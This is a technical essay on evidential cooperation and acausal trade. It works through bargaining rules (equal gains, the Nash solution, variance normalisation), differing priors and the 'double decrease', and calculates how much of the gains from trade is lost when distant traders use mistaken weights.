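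How much a mistake changes the weights depends on the rule. If a trader overestimates A's no-trade outcome by 10%, its ratio of A's weight to B's rises by 18% under equal gains and by 12% under the Nash solution (own calculation). Treutlein notes that the Nash solution is continuous, so a slightly wrong description of the situation leads to a slightly wrong compromise. Variance normalisation doesn't use the no-trade outcome, so this mistake doesn't affect it, but for the same reason it can't ensure that anyone does better than without trade.

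A mistake about scale has no effect under the Nash solution or variance normalisation. Under equal gains, a trader who mistakenly doubles B's scale would aim for 3.76 for A and 1.38 for B. Both still gain, which is why Oesterheld thinks a wrong scale does less harm here than in a plain sum. If a trader started with weights of 3 to 1 and multiplied B's scale by four, A would get only 2.4 (own calculations).

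### A player who loses

Treutlein holds that a compromise has to leave every player better off by their own estimate, since rational players would otherwise decline it. His Example 7 shows that variance normalisation can violate this condition. Player 1 chooses between a₁ and b₁, and player 2 between a₂ and b₂. If player 1 chooses b₁ instead of a₁, player 1 loses one unit and player 2 gains three. If player 2 chooses b₂ instead of a₂, player 1 loses three units and player 2 loses one. If each follows their own interest, they choose a₁ and a₂, and both get 0.

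| Choices | Player 1's utility | Player 2's utility | Sum after normalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a₁, a₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| a₁, b₂ | −3 | −1 | −0.3 |
| b₁, a₂ | −1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| b₁, b₂ | −4 | 2 | −0.1 |

To normalise, Treutlein treats the four outcomes as equally likely. Player 1's utility then averages −2 and player 2's averages 1, and the squared deviations from these averages add up to 10 for each player. He subtracts each player's average from their utilities and divides by 10. The sum of the normalised utilities is highest when the players choose b₁ and a₂, which leaves player 1 with −1 instead of 0.

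This result depends on the assumed distribution over outcomes. Suppose player 1 is equally likely to choose either option, while player 2 chooses b₂ only 5% of the time. Player 2's utility has 3.4 times the variance of player 1's, so dividing by the variance gives player 1's utility 3.4 times as much weight. Because b₁ gives player 2 only three units for the one unit player 1 loses, the weighted sum now favours a₁, and player 1 keeps 0 (own calculation).

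Variance normalisation more often divides by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, because the choice of scale cancels out only then. In that version, player 1 loses under every distribution in which player 2's choice is uncertain. The weights still vary with the distribution, and if the players choose independently, player 1's weight can be anything from a third of player 2's to three times player 2's (own calculations). Traders who guess differently about what is likely to happen would therefore disagree about many other projects.

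The example is less damaging than it looks, because no outcome gives player 1 more than 0, so the players have no gains to share. Treutlein's bargaining model excludes such cases. But variance normalisation can also fail when both sides could gain, as in Oesterheld's pairing of a millionaire with a beggar. Suppose the millionaire holds value system A and has 100 units of resources, while the beggar holds B and has 1. If each player's spending on a value system yields its square root, A gets 10 and B gets 1 without trade. If every division of resources is equally likely, the two utilities have equal variance, so variance normalisation gives them equal weights. Each value system then gets 7.8, which leaves the millionaire worse off than without trade. Weighting A and B 10 to 1 would give both about 9% more than they get without trade (own calculation).

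### Expected weights and the choice of unit

In a weighted sum, a trader can often simplify the calculation by replacing each uncertain weight with its expected value. If B's weight is equally likely to be 1 or 3, an action that creates 10 units for B adds either 10 or 30 to the objective. The average is 20, the same as if the weight were 2.

This assumes that the trader must act before learning more and that the weight isn't correlated with the effect of the action. Suppose that a project creates 10 units for B only if intelligent life often arises in oceans, and that B's weight is 3 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. If both cases are equally likely, the project's expected weighted value is 0.5 × 3 × 10 = 15. Multiplying the expected weight by the expected effect gives only 2 × 5 = 10, which is too low.

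A trader should account for uncertainty about what would benefit B when estimating the effect of an action. Oesterheld notes that a value system can have a high weight and still hardly influence a trader who is very unsure of its content. A trader who also lowered the weight because of this uncertainty would count it twice.

The trader must also measure the weights in the same unit in every possibility, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose an A-holder and a B-holder both think it equally likely that a unit of B's utility is worth 4 units of A's or a quarter of one. The A-holder counts in A's units and gives B an expected weight of (4 + ¼)/2 = 2.125. The B-holder counts in B's units and likewise gives A an expected weight of 2.125. Although their beliefs are identical, they end up with opposite objectives, each giving more weight to the other's utility than to their own.

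The two-envelopes puzzle has the same structure. One envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and you hold one of them. The other contains either double your amount or half of it, which averages 1¼ times your amount, so it seems that you should swap. But by the same argument, you should then swap back. The mistake is using the amount in your hand as a unit, when that amount differs between the two cases. If the envelopes hold $10 and $20, swapping either gains or loses you $10.

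Writers on moral weights (how much the welfare of different animals counts) have met this puzzle. The website Reducing Suffering describes a choice of whether to help two elephants or one human, when it is equally likely that all animals count the same or that an elephant counts a quarter as much as a human. If we count in human units, helping the elephants is worth either 2 or ½, which averages 1¼, and helping the human is worth 1. If we count in elephant units, helping the human is worth more on average, by the same ratio of 1¼ to 1.

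*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* proposes always using human welfare as the unit, because we understand the value of welfare through our own experience. According to the paper, this tends to give other animals higher priority than animal-based units would. Similarly, each trader that counts in its own units ends up favouring the other.

A fixed human unit may work for humans deciding among themselves, but distant traders have no reason to accept it. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* accepts that some ways of combining estimates are inappropriate but argues that the Moral Weights Project avoids them. A reader commenting on the essay asks whether a sentient alien would object to our choosing the human unit. If every trader fixed its own unit, the A-holder and the B-holder would again have opposite objectives.

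Their beliefs about the ratio don't determine the expected weights, because they don't specify how large each unit is in each possibility. Suppose we measure both weights in some outside unit. In the possibility where B's unit is worth more, let the weights be 1 for A and 4 for B. In the other possibility, A's weight must be four times B's, but the weights could be 1 and ¼, 4 and 1, or 16 and 4 (own calculations).

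| A's and B's weights if B's unit is worth 4 of A's | A's and B's weights if it is worth ¼ | Expected weights | B's expected weight divided by A's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 4 | 1 and ¼ | 1 and 2.125 | 2.125 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 and 1 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 16 and 4 | 8.5 and 4 | 0.47 |

The A-holder's calculation assumes that A's unit is worth the same in both possibilities, as in the top row, while the B-holder's calculation assumes that B's unit is, as in the bottom row. A trader can rely on expected weights only if they have a reason to choose one row over the other.

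Such grounds exist for frequencies, because each holder counts as one trader in every case. If A-holders are equally likely to make up 20% or 80% of traders, the ratio of A-holders to other traders is either 1/4 or 4, but the expected shares are 50% each. This assumes that the total number of traders is the same in both cases. If there were ten times as many traders in the case where A is common, the expected numbers would favour A by 2.9 to 1 (own calculation). For the scale of utility, nobody has proposed an outside unit that all traders would recognise.

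The geometric mean doesn't depend on the choice of unit. The geometric mean of 4 and ¼ is √(4 × ¼) = 1, whichever trader's unit is used. It also stays consistent with more than two value systems, because the mean ratio of A to B times the mean ratio of B to C equals the mean ratio of A to C. But in general it doesn't maximise the expected value of anything, and it gives B no weight at all if a trader allows even a 1% chance that B deserves none, perhaps because B has no holders. It is therefore safer to use ordinary expected numbers for the existence and frequency of holders, and to use the geometric mean only for comparisons of scale, where zero is not a realistic possibility.

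### How errors multiply

The ratio between two weights is the product of several uncertain factors. Suppose there are four: how common the holders of each value system are, how much influence they have, how likely they are to cooperate, and the scale of their utility. Here, "uncertain by a factor of 2" means that the true value has about a two-thirds chance of lying between half and twice the estimate, which is one standard deviation either side of the estimate on a log scale.

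When we multiply quantities, we add their logarithms. If the errors are independent, the squares of the logarithms' standard deviations add, so four equal errors combine into one that is twice as large. Four quantities each uncertain by a factor of 2 make the ratio uncertain by a factor of 2² = 4, and four each uncertain by a factor of 3 make it uncertain by a factor of 3² = 9. If all four errors went in the same direction, the ratio would be off by a factor of 2⁴ = 16 or 3⁴ = 81 (own calculations).

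The truth probably lies between these extremes, because the factors aren't fully independent. If some values make a civilisation better at expanding, as Buhler argues, they would be both more common among powerful traders and more influential. A trader who misjudged which values those are would err in the same direction on both factors.

The largest uncertainty tends to dominate. If scale is uncertain by a factor of 10 and the other three factors by a factor of 2 each, the ratio is uncertain by a factor of 13. Knowing the other three perfectly would reduce this to 10, whereas a rule that made scale irrelevant would reduce it to 3.3 (own calculations). This favours the Nash solution, although that solution requires an estimate of the no-trade outcome, which has its own errors.

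Treutlein shows that, when there are many traders, doubt about whether others will cooperate has the same effect as a lower estimate of how common they are. Only the relative chances of cooperating matter. If one in a thousand traders of every kind cooperates, that factor cancels out of the ratio. It doesn't cancel if a trader thinks that those who share its values are more likely to cooperate than those who don't.

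The choice of unit also matters more when uncertainty is wide. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve centred on equal weights. If the ratio is uncertain by a factor of 4, a trader who counts in its own units gives the other value system an expected weight of 2.6, so the A-holder's and the B-holder's ratios differ by a factor of 6.8 even though the two have identical beliefs. If the ratio is uncertain by a factor of 9, the expected weight is 11 and their ratios differ by a factor of about 125 (own calculations).

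These figures describe how far a trader's estimate is likely to be from the truth. The gap between two traders' estimates also depends on whether their errors are shared or divergent. If both are uncertain by a factor of 4 and their errors are unrelated, their ratios will typically differ by a factor of about 7 (own calculation). Later sections calculate the losses from both kinds of error.

### Predicting others who are predicting you

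The equal-gains rule requires a trader to know what everyone would get under the compromise. That depends on what the other traders do, which in turn depends on the weights they have chosen. Lukas Gloor's second CLR post on the subject divides the ideal procedure for setting the weights into five steps:

1. For each value system, rank the promising projects in every situation that a trader might be in.
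2. Adjust projects wherever several value systems would all prefer a joint version.
3. Set preliminary weights according to how common each value system is and how influential its holders are.
4. Predict which projects traders would choose if they roughly followed these weights and were irrational in various ways, and add up what each value system would get.
5. Change the weights, using a fair bargaining solution, until all value systems get roughly equal, variance-normalised benefits.

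The fifth step combines elements of all three rules. Gloor includes it because traders looking for the most total value would otherwise neglect value systems that are hard to benefit. But changing the weights also changes which projects traders choose, so the fifth step makes the prediction in the fourth out of date. An ideal reasoner could repeat the last two steps until the weights stopped changing. However, the other traders are making the same calculation from different evidence, so predicting their choices requires predicting what they expect everyone else to choose. Gloor advises humans not to attempt the procedure.

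The example with three A-holders for every B-holder shows how this can go wrong. Gains are equal if everyone uses weights of 2.2 to 1. Suppose a trader expects half of all traders to use the simple ratio of 3 to 1, which gives A too much. The other half would then have to use 1.7 to 1 to equalise the gains. But every trader may reason this way, and if they all use 1.7 to 1, A gains only 0.47 while B gains 1.00. A trader who expects half of the others to make this correction would have to use 3 to 1 to restore the balance, so the reasoning alternates between the two ratios and never settles (own calculations).

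Traders can escape this cycle by calculating the single ratio that would give equal gains if everyone used it. That ratio is 2.2 to 1, and a trader can find it without predicting anyone's corrections. But this works only if the traders agree on the facts behind the calculation, and it doesn't account for the mistakes that Gloor's fourth step is meant to predict.

Treutlein doubts that anyone can fully separate predicting others from choosing for oneself. A trader must predict what a similar but not identical mind would do in a similar but not identical situation, while that mind tries to predict the trader. The trader's expectations about others may therefore already depend on its own commitments. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft of Treutlein's paper, wrote that this is connected to some of his reasons for doubting that ECL has practical implications for humans.

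Treutlein responds by looking for a solution that traders would be likely to find independently because it is simple and follows from plausible principles. He thinks the Nash solution is the best candidate. His Google Scholar searches consistently returned more than ten times as many papers on it as on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, though he concedes that this may be because Nash is famous and published first. The searches are also weak evidence about what other civilisations would discover, since they cover only one planet. A better argument for the Nash solution is that maximising the product of the gains is a simple idea.

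The Nash solution also shortens the chain of predictions, because it depends on what traders could achieve and not on what they will choose. It still needs a no-trade outcome, and Treutlein calls the choice of one an important open problem, because ECL involves no actual negotiations and it isn't obvious what would happen if they failed. The natural candidate is that every trader pursues only its own values. Another candidate is the threat point from bargaining theory, where players choose their fallback actions to strengthen their bargaining position. Treutlein shows that starting from the threat point can leave a player worse off than if everyone had pursued their own values. Two traders who both use the Nash solution could therefore start from different no-trade outcomes and arrive at different weights.

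## When traders hold different beliefs about who else exists

A trader that knows nothing about distant civilisations still knows its own values, which are evidence about what others value. In the earlier case, A-holders are equally likely to make up 20% or 80% of all traders, so an observer with no values of its own would expect half of the traders to hold A. But a trader is four times as likely to find itself holding A in the 80% case as in the 20% case, so an A-holder should raise its probability for the 80% case from 50% to 80%. It then expects 68% of the other traders to share its values (own calculation). A B-holder who starts from the same prior and reasons the same way expects 68% of them to hold B.

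The weights calculated so far assumed that A-holders and B-holders agreed about how common each value system was. If they have different evidence, their estimates can differ without either side having made a mistake, and more careful thought would not bring the estimates together. When this disagreement leads each side to expect less help from the other, the gains from trade can fall steeply.

### Whether to count one's own values as evidence

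Traders could avoid the disagreement by keeping to whatever compromise they would have chosen before learning their own values. Armstrong (2017) argues in *Acausal trade*, a series of blog posts, that an existing agent gains nothing from this. Suppose you learn that there was a 50% chance that someone with radically different values would have existed in your place. If the two possible versions of you could have negotiated beforehand, both might have agreed to serve both sets of values. But you already exist with your actual values, so serving the other set would sacrifice some of what you value without benefiting you. An agent can often benefit from committing to a policy in advance, but it can't do so before it exists. Armstrong allows for exceptions, such as an agent that thinks it may be a simulation in which the deal is being negotiated, or one that faces a large network of agents who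 enforce such deals.

Treutlein also lets traders learn from their own values, because he wants to model traders whose beliefs differ.

An unusual agent may infer from its own existence that its kind is fairly common, but only agents of that kind can make the inference, as another post in the *Acausal trade* series explains. Suppose there is a 1% chance that C-holders make up a tenth of all traders and a 99% chance that they make up one in a million. A C-holder becomes almost certain that C is common and expects about 10% of other traders to hold it. An A-holder, whose own values are almost no evidence of how common C is, expects about 0.09% (own calculation). The A-holder will therefore do very little for C, however sure C-holders are that there are many of them. The post concludes that there may be no trade at all if all agents are unusual enough and want sufficiently different things.

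### Types and a common prior

Treutlein models the traders as players in a Bayesian game, in which players are unsure about one another's characteristics. Each trader has a type, which consists of its values and its options for promoting its own and others' values. Before learning their own types, all traders hold the same probability distribution over everyone's types, called the common prior. They all know this distribution and the number of traders.

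When a trader learns its type, it updates the common prior. The result is p(s | t), the probability that a trader of type t gives to any other trader being of type s. In the opening example, p(A | A) is 0.68 and p(A | B) is 0.32. If utilities are additively separable and a trader's universe makes no difference apart from its type, the expected utility of a trader of type t is

u(t→t) + (n − 1) × [p(s₁ | t) × u(s₁→t) + p(s₂ | t) × u(s₂→t) + …]

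Here n is the number of traders, and u(s→t) is the utility that a trader of type s creates for type t. The trader's own contribution appears once, and each of the other n − 1 traders adds the expected amount in the square brackets.

A trader's own contribution matters a lot when there are few traders. In one of Treutlein's examples, there are three traders, and each is equally likely to hold either value system, whatever the others hold. Counting itself, an A-holder therefore expects two A-holders and one B-holder. If returns follow the quarter circle, the best compromise then gains each side 12%, compared with 41% if traders expected equal numbers of A- and B-holders. With 101 traders, the gain is 40% (own calculations).

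When there are very many traders, each can ignore its own contribution, and whether trade is worthwhile depends on its beliefs about the others. A compromise benefits type t if t expects to gain more from other types than it expects to lose when traders of its own type divert resources to others. Both amounts are weighted by how likely t thinks the traders concerned are to exist, so halving a type's probability has the same effect as halving what that type can do for t. However, Treutlein notes that this many-trader simplification may fail if there are about as many types as traders. The expected number of traders of any one type then stays small however many traders there are, so the situation could resemble a game with only a few players.

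The number of traders also determines whether cooperation benefits traders who act alike. Suppose that two value systems are equally likely and that each trader can create either 2 units of value for each system or 3 units for its own system and none for the other. With two traders, each expects 4 units if both cooperate and 4.5 if neither does, because it creates 3 itself and has a half chance of gaining 3 from the other. With n traders, the totals are 2n and 1.5n + 1.5, so cooperation is better when there are more than three traders (own calculation from Treutlein's payoffs).

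Treutlein formalizes this reasoning with the dependency equilibrium, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. Traders may believe that their choices are correlated, and in equilibrium each takes the action with the highest expected utility given what that action reveals about the others. He proves that the Nash solution is a dependency equilibrium if its starting point is the outcome in which everyone pursues their own values. But so is every other outcome that is at least as good for every type as that starting point, so traders can't use the concept to choose among these compromises.

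### Doubt about whether others cooperate

Treutlein argues that a trader's doubt about whether its partners will cooperate acts like a lower belief that they exist. The argument first divides each type into traders who decide by the same procedure as the trader in question and traders who don't. If the second group's choices are independent of the trader's own, they contribute the same amount whatever it does, so it can ignore them when comparing its options. The trader then weights each type by its belief in that type, multiplied by the chance that a trader of that type decides as it does.

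For example, an A-holder may think that half of the other traders hold A and half hold B, but that 90% of A-holders and only 30% of B-holders reason as it does. Then 45% of the other traders are A-holders who reason as it does and 15% are B-holders who do, so it should act as if 75% of its partners shared its values (own calculation). DiGiovanni suspects that agents correlate mainly with those who share their values, which would have this effect. Treutlein concedes that complete independence is not entirely realistic, because a cooperator might believe that its cooperation makes traders with other decision procedures less likely to cooperate.

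### The double decrease

The rarity of a value system does not by itself reduce the gains. If types are independent, a trader can infer nothing about others' values from its own, and all traders hold the same beliefs. This was true in the earlier example with three A-holders for every B-holder, where both sides gained under the Nash solution. The B-holders gained proportionally more because they had more helpers.

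In another example, Treutlein makes the value systems equally common according to the prior, but lets each trader believe that any other trader shares its values with probability p. Returns are again square roots. Without trade, a fraction p of the other traders create 1 unit each for the trader's value system and the rest create nothing, so it expects p per trader. Under a compromise in which everyone creates a for their own value system and b for the other, it expects pa + (1 − p)b. On the quarter circle, this sum is largest when the arrow (a, b) points in the direction (p, 1 − p), where it equals √(p² + (1 − p)²). The proportional gain is therefore

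√(p² + (1 − p)²)/p − 1

The gain is about 41% at p = 0.5, as in the running example, and falls to 5.4% at p = 0.75 and 0.6% at p = 0.9. In the opening example, where p = 0.68, it is 10.5%. So in that example, the evidence traders get from their own values removes about three quarters of the gain, even though all of them are reasonable (own calculations from the formula).

The table compares these figures with the gains when utility is the logarithm of the resources spent, a case the next subsection explains. All figures are recalculated from Treutlein's formulas.

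| Chance that another trader shares one's values | Share of resources given to the other value system (square root) | Gain (square root) | Gain (logarithm, 100 units) | Gain (logarithm, 10⁹ units) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 0.005% | none | 0.7% |

Armstrong called this pattern a "double decrease". A trader who thinks partners are less likely to exist expects help from fewer of them. Those partners have the same doubts about the trader's value system, so each also gives less. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance that another trader is a partner falls by a factor of 5 and the utility each partner creates for the trader falls by a factor of 6.4, so the help the trader expects falls by a factor of 32 (own calculation).

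The problem remains if partners keep giving half of their resources. Every trader then creates 0.707 for each value system, and so expects 0.707 whatever its beliefs. Anyone who thinks that more than 70.7% of the others share its values would do better not to trade (own calculation). At 70.7%, the odds of meeting a partner are 0.414 to 1, the same as the threshold for correlations in the original example. Traders with skewed beliefs can still gain from trade, but only by giving less.

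### Logarithmic returns

Returns diminish much faster when utility grows with the logarithm of resources than when it grows with their square root. Treutlein connects the logarithmic case with Eric Drexler's "Paretotopia" proposal, in which securing the gains from trade at all matters vastly more than increasing one's share of them.

Suppose each trader has r units of resources. Under the compromise, it spends pr units on its own value system and (1 − p)r on the other. Its expected value per trader is p log(pr) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)r), compared with p log r without trade. If r is a billion, trade raises expected value by about 93% at p = 0.5, 30% at p = 0.75 and 9% at p = 0.9.

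Here only one of the two decreases is large, because a higher p makes partners less likely without making them much less helpful. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, each partner gives 10% of its resources instead of 50%, but the logarithm of 100 million is only 8% smaller than the logarithm of 500 million. As r grows without limit, the gain approaches (1 − p)/p, which is 11% at p = 0.9 (own calculations). With only 100 units, the smaller gift matters more, and the gain at p = 0.9 is about 3%.

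Trade stops when (1 − p)r falls to 1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero and the gift then creates no utility. With 100 units, this happens when a trader thinks only 1% of the others hold the other value system, and with a billion units, when the trader thinks only one in a billion do. Treutlein writes that no trade is possible if p exceeds 1/r, but this looks like a mistake, because it would rule out trade in every case he plots.

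Traders therefore need to know how quickly returns diminish as well as how common the value systems are. A civilisation that is 90% sure others share its values could reasonably ignore ECL if returns follow a square root, but not if they follow a logarithm and resources are vast. Both curves are toy assumptions, and these examples don't show which is closer to the returns real civilisations face.

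### What the common prior does

To calculate a compromise, an A-holder needs to know what B-holders expect to get from it, which depends on B-holders' beliefs. With a common prior, an A-holder can work out those beliefs by calculating what it would believe if it held B, and a B-holder who does the same calculation gets the same answer. In the example with the rare value system C, a C-holder expects 10% of traders to hold C but can work out that A-holders expect only 0.09%.

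The common prior also limits how far beliefs can diverge. In Treutlein's model, two given traders are as likely to hold A and B respectively as B and A. So if A and B are equally common under the prior, A-holders must doubt that B-holders exist exactly as much as B-holders doubt that A-holders exist. Without a common prior, each side could misjudge the other's doubts.

Suppose A-holders believe that 75% of other traders share their values, assume that B-holders believe 75% hold B, and give B 10% of their resources. But B-holders believe that 90% of traders hold B, assume that A-holders are equally confident about A, and give A only 1.2%. If B-holders had also given 10%, A-holders would have done 5.4% better than without trade. Instead they do 1.5% worse, while B-holders do 2.9% better, with each group's result calculated from its own beliefs about how common the value systems are (own calculation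 for square-root returns).

Treutlein calls the common prior unrealistic, at least for ECL among humans. He warns that dropping it could reduce the gains further, or "could completely break the analysis". A common prior would require civilisations that had never met to start with the same probabilities for how often life arises, what evolution makes it value and which kinds of mind come to dominate. He suggests giving each trader its own starting distribution, but leaves this to future research.

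### Parties with known but different priors

A result about two parties who build a machine together shows what an optimal compromise looks like when priors differ. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagines two people, companies or states that must agree on a policy for a machine that will act for both. They have different utility functions and different beliefs about how the world works, and each knows what the other believes. A Pareto optimal policy must then choose, after every observation, the action that maximises

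w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[u₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[u₂]

The w's are the weights the parties agree on at the start. P₁ is the probability party 1 assigned to what the machine has observed so far, given the machine's actions, and E₁[u₁] is the utility party 1 would now expect for itself. The machine judges each party's utility by that party's own beliefs, and it shifts priority towards whichever party better predicted the machine's observations.

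In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will either divide a cake between them or give it all to one of them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. They disagree about how the cake will look to the robot's sensors. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance it will look red and a 10% chance it will look green, and Bob thinks the opposite. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from sharing the cake.

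No fixed weights produce this policy. If Alice's share of the total weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always divides the cake. Below one third, Bob always gets everything, and above two thirds, Alice does. At exactly one third or two thirds, sharing the cake ties with giving it all to one person, but Critch shows that however the robot breaks the tie, every policy with fixed weights is worse than the bet for at least one of the two people. Critch's rule starts with equal weights and multiplies Alice's by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1 when the robot sees red. The ratio becomes 9 to 1, so Alice gets the cake.

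If the traders share the same beliefs, they assign the same probability to every observation, so these probability factors cancel, leaving Harsanyi's weighted sum with fixed weights. Fixed weights are therefore optimal for traders with the same beliefs, but generally not for traders with different ones. When beliefs differ, a trader who used its own probabilities to estimate everyone's gains would miss improvements that all the traders would have welcomed in advance.

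Treutlein's square-root example follows the same pattern if we treat a trader's type as the observation. At p = 0.75, A-holders assign a probability of 75% to another trader holding A, while B-holders assign 25%. Starting from equal weights, an A-holder should weight A three times as much as B, and a B-holder should do the reverse. These weights produce the 5.4% gain. Everyone still uses the same weights for the value systems' expected utilities, as Theorem 6 requires, but the holders of each value system calculate those expectations from their own beliefs.

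If traders agree on how common each set of values is but disagree about something else, the disagreement can increase the gains from trade. Suppose everyone knows that A and B are equally common, but A-holders firmly believe that 80% of civilisations of every kind arise in oceans, and B-holders firmly believe that 20% do. Under Critch's rule, traders in oceans weight A four times as much as B, and traders on land do the reverse. With square-root returns, both sides expect to gain 65% over not trading, compared with 41% under equal weights. But at least one side must be wrong, and if A-holders are right, B-holders end up 22% worse off than without trade (own calculations).

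Distant traders would find this rule hard to apply because they don't know one another's priors. Critch makes what he calls a critical assumption, that the parties' beliefs are common knowledge, so each has already taken the other's opinion into account and still disagrees. If Bob has seen something Alice hasn't, she should treat his beliefs as information and may want to revise her own. A trader who suspects that distant B-holders disagree with it about oceans can't ask whether they have better evidence or just a different prior. It should learn from them if they have better evidence and accept the bet if they don't.

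The timing also differs, because Alice and Bob agree on their policy before the robot sees the cake, whereas traders have usually seen what kind of world they live in before they consider a compromise. Armstrong's objection to late insurance may therefore apply, since a B-holder in an ocean who is asked to favour A is being asked to honour a bet that it never had the chance to make.

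## How much is lost when traders use different weights

When traders start from different priors, different weights can be part of the best compromise. Most differences in weights, though, will come from mistakes, such as a poor survey or a badly chosen unit. By Theorem 6, such differences waste gains from trade when trade-offs are smooth, but the theorem doesn't quantify the loss. In his conclusion, Treutlein leaves open how quickly the gains shrink when agents use different models or choose different bargaining solutions, and which value systems would bear the loss.

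The loss from using different weights can be calculated exactly in the running example, where the correct weights are equal and trade raises each value system from 1 to 1.414. The figures below are this report's own calculations unless a source is named.

### Errors that differ between traders

Suppose that each trader overweights its own values by a factor k. An A-holder then maximises ka + b, and the best point on its quarter circle is a = k/√(1 + k²), b = 1/√(1 + k²). The B-holder chooses the mirror image. Adding the two contributions, each value system gets

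(1 + k)/√(1 + k²)

The share of the gains that survives is the outcome minus the no-trade outcome of 1, divided by 0.414, the gain under the correct weights.

| Factor k by which traders overweight their own values | Share of resources given to the other value system | Each value system gets | Share of the gains kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no error) | 50% | 1.414 | 100% |
| 1.1 | 45% | 1.413 | 99.6% |
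| 1.5 | 31% | 1.387 | 93% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.342 | 82% |
| 3 | 10% | 1.265 | 64% |
| 4 | 6% | 1.213 | 51% |
| 9 | 1.2% | 1.104 | 25% |

Oesterheld was right that tilting is wasteful, but small errors in the weights waste very little in this example. If every trader counted the other's utility at 0.8 of its own (k = 1.25), the kind of tilt Oesterheld worried about, they would keep 98% of the gains.

Both value systems do better than without trade even at k = 9, and at any other k, because (1 + k)² is always larger than 1 + k². A trader loses almost nothing by giving the first bit of help to others, which Treutlein, following the economist Robin Hanson, calls "marginal charity".

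The formula also holds when traders aren't selfish. Suppose that half of all traders, whatever they value, overweight A by a factor k, and the other half overweight B by the same factor. Because utilities are additively separable, each value system's total depends only on which points the traders choose, not on who chooses them. These traders choose the same mix of points as selfish traders would, so each value system again gets (1 + k)/√(1 + k²) per pair of traders. A civilisation that tries to be impartial but misjudges the weights by a factor of 2 in a random direction therefore loses as much as one that gives its own values double weight.

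With only one A-holder and one B-holder, the outcome also depends on luck. If each misjudges the weights by a factor of 2 in a random direction, both lean towards A a quarter of the time, giving A 1.789 and B 0.894, and the reverse happens another quarter of the time. Otherwise their errors point in opposite directions and each value system gets 1.342, which is also each one's average over all cases.

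Real errors would vary in size. Suppose each trader's error in the ratio follows a bell curve on a log scale, independently of other traders' errors. If the typical error (one standard deviation) is a factor of 2, traders keep 86% of the gains. At a factor of 4, the combined size of the four separate twofold uncertainties described earlier, they keep 66%, and at a factor of 9 they keep 50%. These shares are higher than the table's because about two thirds of traders err by less than the typical amount.

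The mistake about units has the same form. Two traders with identical beliefs, each counting in its own unit, gave the other value system a weight of 2.125. Each then spends 82% of its resources on the other's values. Overweighting the other's values by a factor of k loses as much as overweighting one's own by the same factor, so each value system gets 1.331 and about 80% of the gains survive. When the ratio is uncertain by a factor of 4, about 70% of the gains survive, and at a factor of 9 only about a fifth do, even though the traders agree on all the facts.

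Traders lose less when they choose different bargaining rules. In the earlier example with three A-holders for every B-holder, equal gains gave A 2.2 times B's weight, and weights proportional to the number of holders gave A 3 times B's weight. If half of all traders use each ratio, four traders together produce 3.72 for A and 1.46 for B, compared with 3 and 1 without trade. Agreeing on a ratio in between would raise both totals by only 0.14%. If half use equal weights and half use 3 to 1, A gets 3.31 and B gets 2.05, and agreement would raise both by 2.7%. These small losses are reassuring for Treutlein's question about bargaining solutions, although the choice of rule still determines how much each side gets.

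### Errors that all traders share

Now suppose everyone overweights A by a factor of k. All traders choose the same point, so A gets 2k/√(1 + k²) and B gets 2/√(1 + k²). As with the earlier weights of two to one, the outcome is Pareto optimal, so in that sense nothing is wasted. But B's total falls below its no-trade outcome of 1 when k exceeds √3, or about 1.73.

Even small errors in the weights matter when both traders err in the same direction. An A-holder who gives A 10% too much weight raises its output for A from 0.707 to 0.740 and lowers its output for B from 0.707 to 0.673. If the B-holder gives B 10% too much weight, it does the reverse. The changes nearly cancel, and each value ends up 0.0016 lower, which is 0.4% of its gain from trade. If the B-holder also gives A 10% too much weight, A gains 0.066 and B loses 0.069. B's loss is a sixth of its gain from trade, about 40 times the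 loss when the traders err in opposite directions.

This happens because, near the best compromise, moving a little effort from B to A adds almost exactly as much to A as it takes from B. If it added more, the traders would already have moved the effort. When errors point in opposite directions, these gains and losses nearly cancel, leaving a small difference that grows with the square of the error. For small errors, the share of the gains lost is about 0.43 × (ln k)², so a 5% error loses 0.1% of the gains and a 10% error loses 0.4%. When errors point the same way, neither side's gain or loss cancels, and the benefit that moves from B to A grows in direct proportion to the error.

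Shared and divergent errors give the same combined total for A and B. At k = 2, this total is 2.683, compared with 2.828 under the correct weights. A trader who thought a shared error was equally likely to favour either value system would expect 1.342 for her own values, the same as she would get with divergent errors. But shared errors would be much riskier for her, because she would get either 1.789 or 0.894.

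Two civilisations that rely on the same mistaken theory about how evolution shapes values will make similar errors in their weights, whereas accidents of their own histories will make their errors differ. Closer agreement between traders is therefore no sign that the weights are right. A trader also can't tell from its own estimate which kind of error it is making.

### How the trade-offs change the loss

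Treutlein observes that the shape of each trader's frontier determines how much trade is possible. It also determines how much is lost through errors in the weights, because it determines how far traders shift their effort when the weights change.

If returns barely diminish, a small error in the weights shifts a lot of resources. Suppose that utility is the resources spent raised to the power 0.9, instead of 0.5 as in a square root. Correct weights then give each value system only 7% more than it gets without trade. Traders who overweight their own values by 10% spend 72% of their resources on them and keep 86% of the gains. Traders who give their own values twice the correct weight (k = 2) spend 99.9% on them and keep less than 2% of the gains. Under square-root returns, they would keep more than four-fifths.

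Much less is lost when returns are logarithmic. If each trader has a billion units of resources, traders who overweight their own values by a factor of 9 keep 95% of the gains. They still give the other value system a tenth of their resources, which at this scale creates nearly as much utility as half would.

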